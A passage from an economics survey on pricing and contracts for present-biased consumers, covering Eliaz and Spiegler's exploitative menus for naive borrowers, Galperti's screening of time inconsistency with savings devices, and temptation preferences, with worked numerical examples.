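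The firm's gain is proportional to the size of the bet, so it should not bet where ψ is negative, and where ψ is positive it should raise the stakes as far as the later self's choice allows. Kőszegi drew a similar lesson from Eliaz and Spiegler's later model of optimistic customers, concluding that contracts should involve either no speculation or a substantial amount. A small bet with slightly naive people would earn little from them and be far more attractive to very naive people.

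For each exploited type, the firm chooses the real action a that maximises

ψ(θ)[Δ + v(a) − u(a)] + u(a) − c(a).

Apart from the constant ψΔ, this equals (1 − ψ)u(a) + ψv(a) − c(a). The real action therefore suits a weighted average of the two selves' preferences, and the later self's weight grows with naivety. A fully naive person has ψ = 1, so her real action is the one the firm would choose if it could see her type, but she pays a lower price because she keeps a rent.

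The cut-off is the highest θ at which the maximum of this expression equals S, the profit from the commitment contract. It is always above zero because ψ(0) is negative, so the firm leaves some people at the sophisticated end unexploited, however naive the population is overall.

It exploits somebody if, and only if,

max[v(a) − c(a)] + max[u(a) − v(a)] > max[u(a) − c(a)].

The left-hand side is the profit from a person known to be fully naive, and the right-hand side is S. The sum of two maxima is never less than the maximum of the sum, so the condition fails only if a single action maximises both v − c and u − v. Balzer and Young conclude that firms exploit naive consumers in all but this special case. A gym customer with β = 0.8 falls into the special case. On the day, a visit is worth 0.8 × 8 − 6 = 0.4 to her, so she goes even without a penalty. Attendance maximises both v and u − v,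 and the two maxima, 0.4 and 1.6, add up to the 2 that the gym can earn from compulsory attendance. Her bias does not change what she does, so the gym cannot profit by betting against her forecast. The condition does not depend on the distribution of types, although the distribution affects how many people the firm exploits.

### Why the firm excludes nobody and earns most from the most naive

Unlike the textbook seller's low-quality contract, the commitment contract tempts nobody away from another contract. Everyone, including a very naive person, values it at zero, so the firm need not pay her to stay away from it. As long as S is positive, the firm can sell it, undistorted, to all the sophisticated and slightly naive people without giving up profit on its other contracts. The firm excludes these people from its bets but still trades with them. Rents arise only among the people it exploits,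 where one person's contract tempts others who are more naive.

The firm's profit per person never falls as naivety rises. If the firm earned less from very naive people than from some moderately naive type, it could delete the contracts meant for the very naive. They would then choose the moderately naive type's contract, because they prefer it to the contracts meant for less naive people even more strongly than that type does. The firm would earn more, so the original menu could not have been the most profitable one.

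By similar arguments, the price of the imaginary action and a person's long-run utility, u(aᵥ) − pᵥ, each fall or stay the same as θ rises. The most naive customers get the worst deal on the menu while believing they have the best.

### A credit card with two kinds of borrower

Eliaz and Spiegler apply these steps to a credit card. A borrower chooses a loan between 0 and 1. The later self values every unit at 1. The signing self values each unit at 1 up to a loan of ½, and at ½ beyond that. A full loan is therefore worth 0.75 to the signing self and 1 to the later self. Suppose lending costs the company 0.60 per unit and θ is uniformly distributed.

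The best loan by the signing self's tastes is ½, because each unit beyond that is worth 0.50 and costs 0.60. The commitment contract lends ½ for 0.50 and makes larger loans too expensive for the later self. Lending ½ costs 0.30, so the contract earns 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20.

For the exploitative contract, the bait has to maximise u − v. This difference is zero for loans up to ½ and negative beyond, so Δ = 0 and a loan of ½ will serve. If the real loan is 1, the size of the bet is q = 0 + 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The company's net gain from type θ is then (2θ − 1) × 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.5θ − 0.10. This equals 0.20 at θ = 0.6, which is the cut-off. (In general the cut-off in this example equals the unit cost of lending. One sentence in Eliaz and Spiegler's discussion puts it at ½, but their derivation does not.)

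A more direct calculation gives the same answer. For everyone above θ₀ to accept the full loan, the company can charge at most 0.75 + 0.25θ₀. Its average profit per customer is then 0.20θ₀ + (1 − θ₀)(0.15 + 0.25θ₀), which is 0.23 at a cut-off of 0.4, 0.24 at 0.6 and 0.23 again at 0.8. Like a typical monopolist, the company sells fewer full loans so that it can charge more for each.

| | Commitment contract | Exploitative contract |
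|---|---|---|
| Who signs | θ below 0.6 | θ above 0.6 |
| Loan expected if tastes stay the same | ½ for 0.50 | ½ for 0.40 |
| Actual loan and price | ½ for 0.50 | 1 for 0.90 |
| Company's profit | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Long-run utility of the borrower | 0 | −0.15 |

The borrower at the cut-off expects a gain of 0.10 with probability 0.6 and a loss of 0.15 with probability 0.4, which average to zero. Once her tastes change, the second half of the loan costs 0.50 and is worth 0.50 to her, so she is just willing to take it.

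The exploited borrower ends up 0.15 worse off by the long-run criterion, but the company makes only 0.10 more from her than from a sophisticated one. The other 0.05 is lost to both of them, because the second half of the loan costs 0.30 to provide and is worth 0.25 to the self who signed. (The later self values it at 0.50 and comes out 0.10 ahead on the whole contract.)

The waste can be much larger. In another of Eliaz and Spiegler's examples, based on casino players' clubs, gambling is costless to provide, and the signing self values it at 0.5 in moderation and at nothing in excess. Guests with θ above 5/6 join the club, gamble to excess and pay 0.625, while everybody else pays 0.5 for moderate play. The casino earns 0.125 more from each club member than from an ordinary guest, and the member loses 0.625.

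In the credit-card example, an ordinary borrower would never choose the commitment contract, because the same loan of ½ is cheaper under the exploitative one. Eliaz and Spiegler think only a wish for commitment can explain such a choice.

### Hidden differences protect the naive

If the company could see θ, it would charge each borrower the most she would accept. A full loan would then cost 0.75 + 0.25θ, and selling it would be more profitable than selling the commitment contract to any borrower with θ above 0.2.

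| θ | Loan and price if θ is hidden | Long-run utility | Loan and price if θ is known | Long-run utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ½ for 0.50 | 0 | ½ for 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.4 | ½ for 0.50 | 0 | 1 for 0.85 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | 1 for 0.90 | −0.15 | 1 for 0.95 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 1 for 0.90 | −0.15 | 1 for 1.00 | −0.25 |

The company's inability to see θ thus protects borrowers in two ways. The company doesn't exploit people with θ between 0.2 and 0.6, because a contract attractive enough for them would force it to cut the price for everyone more naive. People with θ above 0.6 pay only what the least naive among them will accept. The company's average profit is 0.24, compared with 0.28 if it could see θ.

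In this model, the protection for naive borrowers comes from the partially naive, not the fully sophisticated. If the market contained only borrowers with θ = 0 and θ = 1, the company could charge the naive ones 1.00 (less a token discount to win them over), just as if it knew who they were.

### One exploitative contract or many

In the credit card example, the firm needs only one exploitative contract because the utility functions are made of straight lines. With curved utility functions, the firm may offer a different contract for each degree of naivety. Suppose that u(a) = 2a − a², v(a) = 3a − a², each unit costs 1 to provide and θ is again uniform. The difference u − v is −a, so the bait is to use nothing. The cut-off is ½, where ψ turns positive. Above it, the formula for the real action gives a = θ.

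| θ | Amount used | Total paid | Payment she expects to keep for using nothing | Firm's profit | Long-run utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.750 | none | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.145 | 0.295 | 0.545 | −0.305 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.405 | 0.355 | 0.605 | −0.445 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.625 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.625 |

More naive people get a larger gift for signing, use more and lose more. Someone just above the cut-off of ½ uses almost the same amount as someone just below it but pays 1.00 instead of 0.75, so the firm's extra profit there is a pure transfer. Waste builds up only among the more naive, whose use rises further above what they wanted when they signed.

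In one of Eliaz and Spiegler's own examples, the firm also offers a gift for signing, and the bait is the option of using nothing. A customer sees no point in some form of insurance until she has it, and then wants full cover. The firm pays her ½ to sign and charges 1 for full cover, so a fully insured customer pays a net ½. People with θ below ½ decline. Those above it sign, expecting to cancel and keep the money, but end up fully insured. Eliaz and Spiegler compare this with credit card companies that send a cheque to clients who accept a free trial of a payment-protection plan, and let them cash it even if they cancel. Competition for rivals' customers could also explain a gift, but it doesn't obviously explain why a firm would attach the gift to only one contract on its menu.

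### Three-part tariffs

These menus allow at most two quantities and fine the customer for any other, which few real price lists do. Eliaz and Spiegler therefore asked whether ordinary tariffs could produce the same results. A two-part tariff has a fixed fee and a constant price per unit. A three-part tariff has a fixed fee, one unit price up to a threshold and another above it.

In the example with curved utility functions, the commitment contract must make both possible later selves stop at ½, where a further unit is worth 1 under the old tastes and 2 under the new ones. A two-part tariff fails because no single unit price makes both stop there. A three-part tariff works, with a fee of 0.25 and a price of 1 per unit up to ½ and 2 per unit after that. With the old tastes she has no reason to buy more at 2 per unit, and with the new tastes she has no reason to stop sooner at 1 per unit.

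The contract for a fully naive customer also has three parts. The firm pays her 0.375 for signing, charges 5 per unit for the first quarter of a unit and charges 1 per unit beyond that. She expects her tastes to stay the same, in which case no amount of use would be worth the price, so she plans to keep the 0.375 and use nothing. Once her tastes have changed, the low price after the first quarter makes up for the high price before it, and she is just willing to use one full unit, for a net total price of 1.625.

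Eliaz and Spiegler prove that, under fairly general conditions, three-part tariffs can implement the optimal menu but two-part tariffs cannot. Both selves' utility functions must be increasing and strictly concave and start from the same value, and the later self must always value an extra unit more than the signing self does. The cost function must be convex, and the signing self's best action must lie strictly between the extremes.

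The result does not settle whether the unit price should rise or fall with use. It falls in the exploitative tariff above but rises in the credit card tariff, which has a fee of 0.15 and charges 0.50 per unit up to ½ and 1 per unit beyond that. The direction depends on where the two selves begin to disagree. With the credit card, they agree about the first half of the loan, so the company can use it as bait. When the later self wants more from the first unit onwards, the best bait is the option of using nothing. Mobile phone plans, which include some minutes and charge steeply for extra ones, look more like the credit card tariff, but Grubb derives the same price pattern from customers who are too sure how much they will use.

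*Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods* (Triviza, 2024) derives a similarly shaped tariff from naivety about habits. Naive consumers do not foresee that using a good today will make them want more of it tomorrow. They get a "bargain then rip-off" tariff, which has a fixed fee and prices early units below cost and later units above cost. Sophisticated consumers get a two-part tariff. The same pattern holds when the firm cannot tell who is sophisticated, but the rents go to different people than in Eliaz and Spiegler's model.

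If the pleasure of the habit outweighs its harm, naive consumers undervalue the contract when they sign, so the firm cannot collect its full value from them in the fixed fee. They keep a surplus they did not expect, and by Eliaz and Spiegler's definition the firm does not exploit them. Sophisticated consumers foresee that surplus and would want the naive tariff too, so the firm has to leave them a rent. By contrast, they earn no rent in Eliaz and Spiegler's model, because the contract meant for naive people looks bad to anyone who forecasts correctly.

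### When some people's tastes do stay the same

One objection is that some people who expect their tastes to stay the same are right. Eliaz and Spiegler allow for this in an extension where each person has both a believed probability θ and a true probability that her tastes will not change. Neither she nor the firm can observe the true probability. The four constraints stay the same because they depend only on what she believes when she signs and what she wants when she acts. But the firm's profit changes because the firm sometimes has to provide the imaginary action at the bargain price.

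Suppose that a quarter of the credit card customers at every level of θ actually keep their old tastes. Under the exploitative contract, each of them borrows ½ for 0.40, and the company makes 0.10 from her instead of the 0.20 it would make from the commitment contract. If the company keeps the same two loan sizes, it does best by raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7 and the two prices to 0.425 and 0.925. Eliaz and Spiegler also expect a higher cut-off. Customers with θ between 0.6 and 0.7 now escape exploitation, but those above 0.7 whose tastes change lose 0.175 instead of 0.15.

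The firm also finds it harder to choose the imaginary action, because its cost now matters. This makes little difference for the credit card, since a loan of ½ is efficient for a person whose tastes do not change. With the insurance plan, every customer with unchanging tastes cancels and leaves with the firm's ½. Balzer and Young point out that a firm generally cannot separate consistent consumers from fully naive ones, because both believe the same thing about themselves and so choose contracts in the same way. Any inefficiency in the bait therefore reduces what the firm can earn from consistent consumers, which limits how far it exploits the naive ones. Eliaz and Spiegler warn that standard methods may no longer solve the firm's problem for general u and v.

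The firm's choice of contracts also depends on how beliefs relate to true probabilities. In the calculation above, people with a high θ were no more likely than others to keep their tastes. If they were, the exploitative contract would attract the customers who collect on it, and the firm would have even less reason to offer it. In the limit, where everyone's θ equals her true probability, the firm again sells one commitment contract to everybody.

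## Screening sophisticated people by the strength of their present bias

One rigid contract is enough for people who forecast correctly if they already know, when they sign, what they will want their later selves to do. Those who don't, like the gym customer who may fall ill, need flexibility as well as commitment. Galperti (2015), in *Commitment, Flexibility, and Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency*, asked what a firm or a government should offer such people when it cannot see how strong their present bias is.

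In period 1, a provider offers contracts, which Galperti calls devices. In period 2 the buyer learns her circumstances (her health, for example), which a number s sums up, and chooses an amount a to save at a price p(a). Only she observes s, so the contract cannot depend on it. Saving a costs her a in current consumption and brings her a retirement benefit b(a), which matters more to her when s is high. Before subtracting the price, the self who signs and the self who chooses value this at

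u₁ = s·b(a) − a  and  u₂ = t·s·b(a) − a.

The number t, which in this application is the buyer's β, measures how consistent she is. A consistent buyer has t = 1, while an inconsistent buyer has a t below 1, so her later self gives retirement too little weight. Each buyer knows her own t when she signs and correctly forecasts what she will do, but the provider knows only how common each t is.

### When the provider can see the bias

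Suppose first that the provider knows t. Let c(a) be its cost of providing a, and let it charge

p(a) = k + t·c(a) − (1 − t)a,

where k is a fixed fee. The later self then maximises

t·s·b(a) − a − p(a) = t[s·b(a) − a − c(a)] − k.

The expression in square brackets is the surplus as the signing self measures it. The later self therefore saves the efficient amount in all circumstances. If provision is free, the scheme is a fixed fee and a reward of 1 − t for each unit saved. People with a lower t need a larger reward, but everyone saves the same amount in the same circumstances.

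A monopolist will offer exactly this. As with the rigid contract, its profit cannot exceed the largest expected surplus measured by the signing self's preferences. That surplus is the same for every t, and the right fixed fee lets the monopolist earn all of it. Galperti credits DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) with an earlier version of the result for a choice between two actions.

The result depends on payments that vary with what the later self does. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a saver who can only restrict her own budget, and so must give up some flexibility to gain commitment.

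### Two buyers and two sets of circumstances

Hiding t changes the provider's problem. Suppose, for example, that saving is all or nothing, costs 1, and is worth s, which is 2 or 0.5 with equal probability. The device costs nothing to provide. The signing self wants to save when s = 2, for a gain of 1, but not when s = 0.5, because she would lose 0.5. Saving only when s = 2 gives an expected surplus of 0.50.

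The later self of a buyer with t = 0.2 values saving at 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 when s = 2 and at 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 when s = 0.5. To make her save only when s = 2, the provider has to charge between 0.6 and 0.9 more for not saving than for saving. With the smallest possible gap, it charges 0.2 for saving and 0.8 for not saving. She pays 0.5 on average and breaks even.

A consistent buyer makes the right choice under any such gap up to 0.5. The inconsistent buyer's device has a gap of 0.6, so a consistent buyer who chose it would save even when s = 0.5, losing 0.5 on the saving itself to avoid the extra charge.

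| Buyer of the device with prices 0.2 and 0.8 | Net value when s = 2 | Net value when s = 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent (t = 0.2) | 0.8 (saves) | −0.8 (does not save) | 0 |
| Consistent (t = 1) | 0.8 (saves) | −0.7 (saves) | 0.05 |

The provider therefore has to leave the consistent buyer a rent of 0.05, which it can do by charging her 0.45 for an account that lets her choose whether to save. The inconsistent buyer doesn't want that account because she would never save in it and would lose the 0.45.

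The monopolist can instead sell the inconsistent buyer a rigid device that makes her save whatever happens. Compulsory saving is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to both buyers, so at a price of 0.25 the consistent buyer gains nothing by choosing it, and the monopolist no longer has to leave her a rent. But the surplus from the inconsistent buyer falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Compared with rigidity, flexibility therefore earns the monopolist 0.25 more on each inconsistent buyer and 0.05 less on each consistent one. If a share γ of buyers are consistent, it prefers flexibility when 0.25(1 − γ) > 0.05γ, which means γ < 5/6.

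If the inconsistent buyer has t = 0.4 instead, the provider doesn't face this choice. Her later self values saving at −0.2 when s = 2 and at −0.8 when s = 0.5, so any price gap between 0.2 and 0.8 makes her save only when s = 2. A gap between 0.2 and 0.5 does this for both buyers. The provider can therefore sell everyone the same device, at 0.3 for saving and 0.7 for not saving, and collect the full surplus of 0.50 without knowing which buyer is which.

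Galperti (2015), in the *Supplement to "Commitment, Flexibility, and Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency"*, gives the general condition for finitely many circumstances. One device serves everybody efficiently if and only if the ratio of the highest t to the lowest is at most the smallest ratio between neighbouring values of s. Here s can be 2 or 0.5, a ratio of 4, so a consistent buyer (t = 1) can share a device with anyone whose t is at least 0.25.

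### Why flexibility creates the rent

When s can take any value in a range, the provider loses this leeway. A consistent buyer then values every device at least as much as an inconsistent buyer does, and strictly more if the device has any flexibility (Galperti, Proposition 4.1).

The first half of the claim follows from both buyers having the same preferences when they sign. With any device, the consistent buyer's later self picks the option that the signing self considers best. The inconsistent buyer's later self picks from the same options, so its choice cannot be better by that standard.

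For the second half, let v = ts be the weight that a later self gives to the retirement benefit. Later selves with the same v make the same choice, so we can write α(v) for the amount each saves and V(v) for the net value each gets from it.

1. In circumstances s, the consistent buyer has v = s, so her signing self gets V(s).
2. The inconsistent buyer has v = ts. Her later self gets V(ts), but her signing self gives the benefit an additional weight of s − ts, and so values the outcome at V(ts) + (s − ts)·b(α(ts)).
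3. As v rises, V grows at the rate b(α(v)). The consistent buyer's advantage is therefore

   V(s) − V(ts) − (s − ts)·b(α(ts)) = ∫ [b(α(v)) − b(α(ts))] dv, taken from ts to s.

4. A later self with a higher v never saves less, so the expression under the integral is never negative. The advantage is zero only if α is constant between ts and s.

Each value of s gives an interval from ts to s. If s varies continuously, these intervals overlap, so the advantage can vanish everywhere only if α is constant across all of them. Everyone then saves the same amount in all circumstances, as they would with a rigid device.

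In the small example, the intervals for t = 0.4 run from 0.2 to 0.5 and from 0.8 to 2. The provider can set prices so that people start saving at a v in the gap between 0.5 and 0.8. For t = 0.2, the intervals run from 0.1 to 0.5 and from 0.4 to 2. The inconsistent buyer saves when s = 2 only if saving starts at a v of 0.4 or less, and 0.4 is inside the lower interval. The consistent buyer gains 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 half the time, which gives the rent of 0.05.

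This rent has a different source from the one in the textbook model, where one buyer values saving more than the other in both periods and so would gain from the other's contract even if it had only one option. In that model, the seller can avoid leaving her a rent only by refusing to trade with the low-valuation buyer. A provider facing present-biased buyers can instead sell them a rigid device, so it never needs to exclude them.

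### Where a monopolist cuts flexibility

When there are more than two possible amounts of saving, a provider can limit flexibility in many ways without removing it entirely, and Galperti's main theorem identifies the best one. The device for an inconsistent buyer narrows the range of saving at both ends, so she saves more than is efficient when s is low and less than is efficient when s is high. She also saves one fixed amount for all s above some level and, in some cases, another fixed amount for all s below some level.

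The supplement has an example with t = 0.9. Saving a is worth 2s√a at retirement, s is equally likely to take any value between 10 and 15, and provision is free. The signing self values saving at 2s√a − a, which is highest at a = s². Efficient saving therefore runs from 100 to 225, and the expected surplus is 158.33. If the provider could see t, it would pay the inconsistent buyer a reward of 0.10 per unit saved and allow only amounts between 100 and 225. A consistent buyer who took this device would save too much, as far as the upper limit allowed, and collect more in rewards. Her gain is 1.51 on average. (The supplement prints 33.18, which does not follow from its own integrals.)

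If half the buyers are consistent, Galperti's formulas imply that the monopolist narrows the inconsistent buyer's range to between 121 and 186. The table compares this device with the two extremes.

| Device for the inconsistent buyer | Amount she saves | Rent per consistent buyer | Surplus lost per inconsistent buyer | Average profit lost per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully flexible | 100 to 225 | 1.51 | 0 | 0.75 |
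| Monopolist's best | 121 to 186 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Rigid | 156.25 | 0 | 2.08 | 1.04 |

The provider raises the smallest saving amount and lowers the largest because the consistent buyer's rent depends on how much saving under the device varies with v. Each change brings that amount closer to all the others. Raising an amount in the middle brings it closer to those above but further from those below, so the two effects partly cancel. In the example, the monopolist leaves saving within about 2 percent of the efficient level for s between roughly 11 and 13.5.

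The fixed amount at the top is always part of the solution. A consistent buyer's later self has a higher v in the same circumstances, so with the inconsistent buyer's device, she chooses the largest amount at a lower s. In the example, she chooses it whenever s is above 12.2, while the inconsistent buyer chooses it only when s is above 13.5. Lowering the largest amount therefore reduces the consistent buyer's gain in more circumstances than it harms the inconsistent buyer.

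The range shrinks further as the share of consistent buyers grows. When more than 5/9 of buyers are consistent, the inconsistent buyer also saves a fixed amount for all s below about 11.1. As the share of consistent buyers approaches 1, the inconsistent buyer's device approaches the rigid one.

The monopolist sets prices that reduce the reward for saving beyond a certain amount and increase the penalty for saving less than a certain amount. A gym could do the same with a contract that pays members for workouts and fines them for missed ones. Galperti points to GymPact, a company that sold such contracts and limited how many workouts it would pay for.

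### When the inconsistent buyer wants the other device

In the textbook model, only the high-valuation buyer wants to switch. Here, when they sign, the two buyers agree on what each amount of saving is worth, so a discount that keeps the consistent buyer from switching may also attract the inconsistent one.

That happens in the supplement's example if both devices are efficient. Suppose the consistent buyer's device charges a flat fee for any amount between 100 and 225, less the discount of 1.51 that stops her from taking the inconsistent buyer's device. An inconsistent buyer with this device would lose 1.43 on average by saving too little, but the discount would still leave her 0.08 ahead. Her own device leaves her with nothing, so she switches.

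The flat-fee device still gives the inconsistent buyer some commitment because it does not let her save less than 100, which protects her when s is low. The provider can remove this minimum without affecting the consistent buyer, who never wants to save less than 100. If it does so and keeps the same flat fee, the inconsistent buyer expects to save as little as 81 and to lose 1.58 instead of 1.43. This loss exceeds the discount, so she stays with her own device.

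The amounts below 100 are unused options. The consistent buyer never chooses them, and the provider includes them only to make her device unattractive to someone else. Galperti shows that the most effective unused option involves the lowest feasible amount, which in this example is saving nothing. The provider offers a refund of 100 to anyone who saves nothing rather than the minimum of 100.

For the consistent buyer, saving 100 is worth 20s − 100. This equals the refund when s = 10 and exceeds it otherwise, so she has no reason to take the refund. The inconsistent buyer's later self values saving 100 at only 18s − 100, so she takes the refund whenever s is below 11.1. Her signing self would lose 20(s − 10) each time, or 2.47 on average. The supplement prints 46.91 for this loss, which again conflicts with its own integrals, but its conclusion still holds. Her total expected loss from choosing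 the wrong device rises to 3.90, well above the discount.

A larger refund would also tempt the consistent buyer. A smaller one would tempt the inconsistent buyer less often, but she would regret it more each time she took it. For some distributions of s, though not this one, a smaller refund is the better deterrent.

Unused options work only if the provider can offer one that is tempting enough. In the example, the option to save about 93, with a suitable refund, is just tempting enough to keep the inconsistent buyer away. If the law required everyone to save at least 95, the provider could no longer give both buyers efficient devices. It would have to distort the consistent buyer's actual saving so that the inconsistent buyer's choices under the same device would differ more from hers. "No distortion at the top" then fails, because the consistent buyer earns the rent.

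Unused options in the inconsistent buyer's device never help. They would only give the consistent buyer more chances to choose differently from the inconsistent one, which would increase the consistent buyer's rent (Galperti 2012, an earlier working paper also called *Commitment, Flexibility, and Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency*).

### Imaginary actions and unused options

Eliaz and Spiegler's menus also contain options that nobody takes, but these imaginary actions attract the person who buys the contract, because she wrongly thinks she may choose them. An unused option in the device instead deters someone else from buying it, because that person correctly expects that she would choose the option and regret it. The person who buys the device correctly expects to ignore the option, so it has no value to her.

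The provider looks for opposite qualities in an imaginary action and an unused option. The best imaginary action is the one whose value to the signing self exceeds its value to the later self by the most. For saving, this difference is (1 − t)s·b(a), which is smallest at the lowest possible a. Galperti's provider uses that amount as an unused option because it wants the later self to be tempted by the option and the signing self to dread it.

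An imaginary action can cost the firm money if some buyers' tastes stay the same. An unused option avoids that problem, but naivety makes it less effective. An inconsistent buyer who overestimates her self-control will underestimate how often she would take the refund, so the refund will deter her less.

This suggests using buyers' stated plans to tell the two apart. If buyers rarely take an attractive option in a contract but say beforehand that they plan to, the option looks like an imaginary action. If they never planned to take it, it may be an unused option, though it may also be there for ordinary reasons. For instance, an account with no minimum balance is simpler to run than one with a minimum.

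### What a planner can achieve

A planner who cares only about surplus does not mind leaving consistent buyers a rent, since the rent is only a transfer. In the small example with t = 0.2, this planner offers the flexible device however many buyers are consistent. Galperti also considers planners who need revenue, by giving profit a weight σ between 0 and 1 and surplus the weight 1 − σ. With σ = ½, each unit of rent counts as a loss of one half, and the planner switches to the rigid device once more than 10/11 of buyers are consistent. A monopolist has σ = 1 and switches at 5/6.

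A government that runs such devices through the tax system therefore wants both to help inconsistent people save the right amount and to collect revenue from consistent people. These aims conflict because the more flexibility it gives the first group, the less it can collect from the second.

A planner with no interest in revenue must also stop inconsistent buyers from taking the wrong device, and this can be harder for a planner than for a monopolist. In the supplement's example with equal numbers of each type of buyer, an inconsistent buyer would lose 1.43 by switching devices. The monopolist's narrower device reduces the consistent buyer's rent to 0.77, which is below 1.43, so the monopolist needs no unused options. The planner wants the inconsistent buyer to have full flexibility, which raises the rent to 1.51, above 1.43, so the planner does need unused options. Galperti proves that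 whenever the monopolist has to add unused options or distort the consistent buyer's saving, the planner must too.

If the law required everyone in that example to save at least 95, the planner would have to distort both devices even though it puts no weight on profit. The distortion would come from hidden information, which public provision does not remove.

These results extend to any finite number of types. When unused options are tempting enough, the least inconsistent type always saves efficiently, and a planner with σ = 0 gets every type to do so. Any provider that gives weight to profit cuts flexibility for at least the most inconsistent type. Galperti argues, without a full proof, that competition would not restore this flexibility.

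The results are more sensitive to what people get if they refuse every device. The main model assumes that refusing is worth zero to everyone. In the small example, however, a consistent person who can save on her own gets the full surplus of 0.50 without a device, while an inconsistent person with t = 0.2 never saves and gets nothing. The flexible device at 0.2 and 0.8 would give the consistent person only 0.05, so she wouldn't choose it. The provider can then sell it to inconsistent buyers without paying any rent or reducing its flexibility. The supplement confirms that, in general, the provider has no reason to distort the inconsistent buyer's device if a consistent buyer's alternatives are already worth more to her than the rent.

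Galperti's distortions are therefore most plausible where the provider also controls the alternatives. A bank that sells a commitment account usually doesn't, because its customers can save elsewhere. A tax authority has more control, since it sets the tax on ordinary saving too.

### Do retirement accounts screen savers?

Americans can save for retirement in taxable accounts or in tax-favoured ones, such as individual retirement accounts (IRAs) and employers' 401(k) plans. Galperti suggests that the taxable accounts resemble the device for consistent savers and the tax-favoured accounts the device for inconsistent ones. The tax-favoured accounts reward deposits and penalise early withdrawals, as a device for present-biased people should. They also cap deposits, which is harder to explain as help with self-control, because present bias makes people save too little. In the model, a cap can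 be explained as a way to deter consistent savers from choosing the device meant for inconsistent ones.

The limits do affect behaviour. Galperti cites figures showing that about 11 percent of 401(k) participants contributed the maximum in 2004, and that only about 5 percent of IRA withdrawals were made before the owner turned 59½, when the tax penalty ends. Amromin found in the early 2000s that 39 percent of US savers did not fully use the tax-favoured accounts, and attributed this to the restrictions on withdrawals.

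But each of these facts has a simpler explanation. A government may cap deposits to stop rich people from sheltering large sums from tax. Galperti replies that the government can observe income, so it need not apply the cap to poor savers. That is a fair point about the ideal policy, but a single cap is easier to legislate and administer, and it rarely binds on people with little to deposit. Amromin's savers may have avoided the restrictions because their incomes were uncertain or they expected to need the money for a house. They would then value access to the money whatever their t. Galperti acknowledges that self-control is only one possible reason for their choice.

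The size of the tax break also makes it unlikely that the main purpose of these accounts is to keep consistent savers out. The 2012 working paper puts the accounts' cost to the federal budget at $711 billion for fiscal years 2010 to 2014, and a subsidy that large gives consistent savers a strong reason to use them. Galperti claims only that the existing rules have broadly the features that would sort savers by self-control.

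Under the model, if the government relaxed the withdrawal penalties on tax-favoured accounts, consistent savers would move their money there from taxable accounts, which have no such penalties. However, anyone who wanted the tax break but needed access to the money would move too. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to measure savers' present bias and check whether those with more of it choose the restricted accounts.

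Commitment contracts may not sort people by the strength of their present bias. Laibson (2015) modelled present-biased people's demand for commitment and concluded that it is "a special case rather than the general case". *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 participants, found little association between taking up a commitment contract and either actual or perceived time inconsistency. If savers are similar, restrictions on deposits and withdrawals will sort them more by how much they need access to their money, or how well they understand the rules, than by their self-control.

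## Temptation preferences and savings rules without side payments

Galperti's buyers pay for commitment only because it changes what they will later do. But a person who expects to resist a temptation may also pay to avoid it, because resisting is unpleasant. Gul and Pesendorfer built this idea into a model of choice in 2001, and others have used the model to study pricing. Amador and colleagues studied savers, keeping Galperti's two selves but removing the rewards and penalties that the provider relies on. People forecast correctly in both models, but buyers in the pricing studies hide their tastes and temptations, while the savers hide only how badly they need money at the time.

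### How one preference can favour a smaller menu

A person first chooses a menu and later chooses an item from it. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, survey models that start from her ranking of the menus themselves. In Gul and Pesendorfer's version she has a commitment utility u, which ranks items when she is bound to them in advance, and a temptation utility τ (tau), which measures how tempting each item is. A menu is worth

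max [u(x) + τ(x)] − max τ(y),

where x and y range over the items on it. She later chooses the item with the highest u + τ. If a more tempting item was available, the temptation utility she gives up is her self-control cost. The menu is therefore worth the commitment utility of her choice minus the cost of making it.

Suppose a gym visit gives an agent a commitment utility of 2 and a temptation utility of −1, while staying at home gives her 0 on both. Compulsory attendance is worth (2 − 1) − (−1) = 2 to her. Under open access, she still goes because 2 − 1 exceeds 0, but the menu is worth only 1 − 0 = 1. She would therefore pay up to 1 to remove the option of staying at home, even though she would not use it. If the visit's temptation utility were −3, she would stay at home under open access and would pay up to 2 for compulsory attendance.

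She never changes her mind, since she ranks compulsory attendance above open access throughout and later makes the choice she expected. An ordinary consumer also has a stable ranking, but values a menu by its best item, so an extra option never makes a menu worse. Gul and Pesendorfer replaced that property with a weaker one, Set Betweenness, under which, if she likes one menu at least as much as another, she ranks the two combined between them, ties included. Together with standard axioms, this implies that she follows either the formula above or Strotz's two-self model. The two-self model is the limit of the formula as τ is multiplied by ever larger numbers. In that limit, she always takes the most tempting item and values the menu by that item's commitment utility.

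### Selling to people who foresee temptation

Esteban, Miyagawa and Shum (2004), in *Nonlinear Pricing with Self-Control Preferences*, studied a monopolist with a single store. Buyers know the menu before they enter and can leave without paying. They share the same commitment utility, u, but differ in their temptation utility, τ, which the seller cannot see. In the paper's numerical example, an item of quality q at price p gives u = q − p and τ = gq − p, and costs q²/2 to provide, so buyers differ only in g. Those with g above 1 are tempted upward, towards better and more expensive items, and those with g below 1 are tempted downward, towards cheaper items or none.

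If everyone is tempted upward, the best menu has one item, quality 1 at a price of 1. No menu is worth more to a buyer than the commitment utility of what she buys, so the seller can charge at most q for quality q, and the profit q − q²/2 is highest at q = 1. The item is also the most tempting option in the store, so buying it takes no self-control. If the seller added quality 2 at 2.50, a buyer with g = 3 would buy it once inside, paying 0.50 more than it is worth to her beforehand. She knows this, so she would stay away. Eliaz and Spiegler's casino can profit from such an offer only because its naive guests do not foresee that they will accept it.

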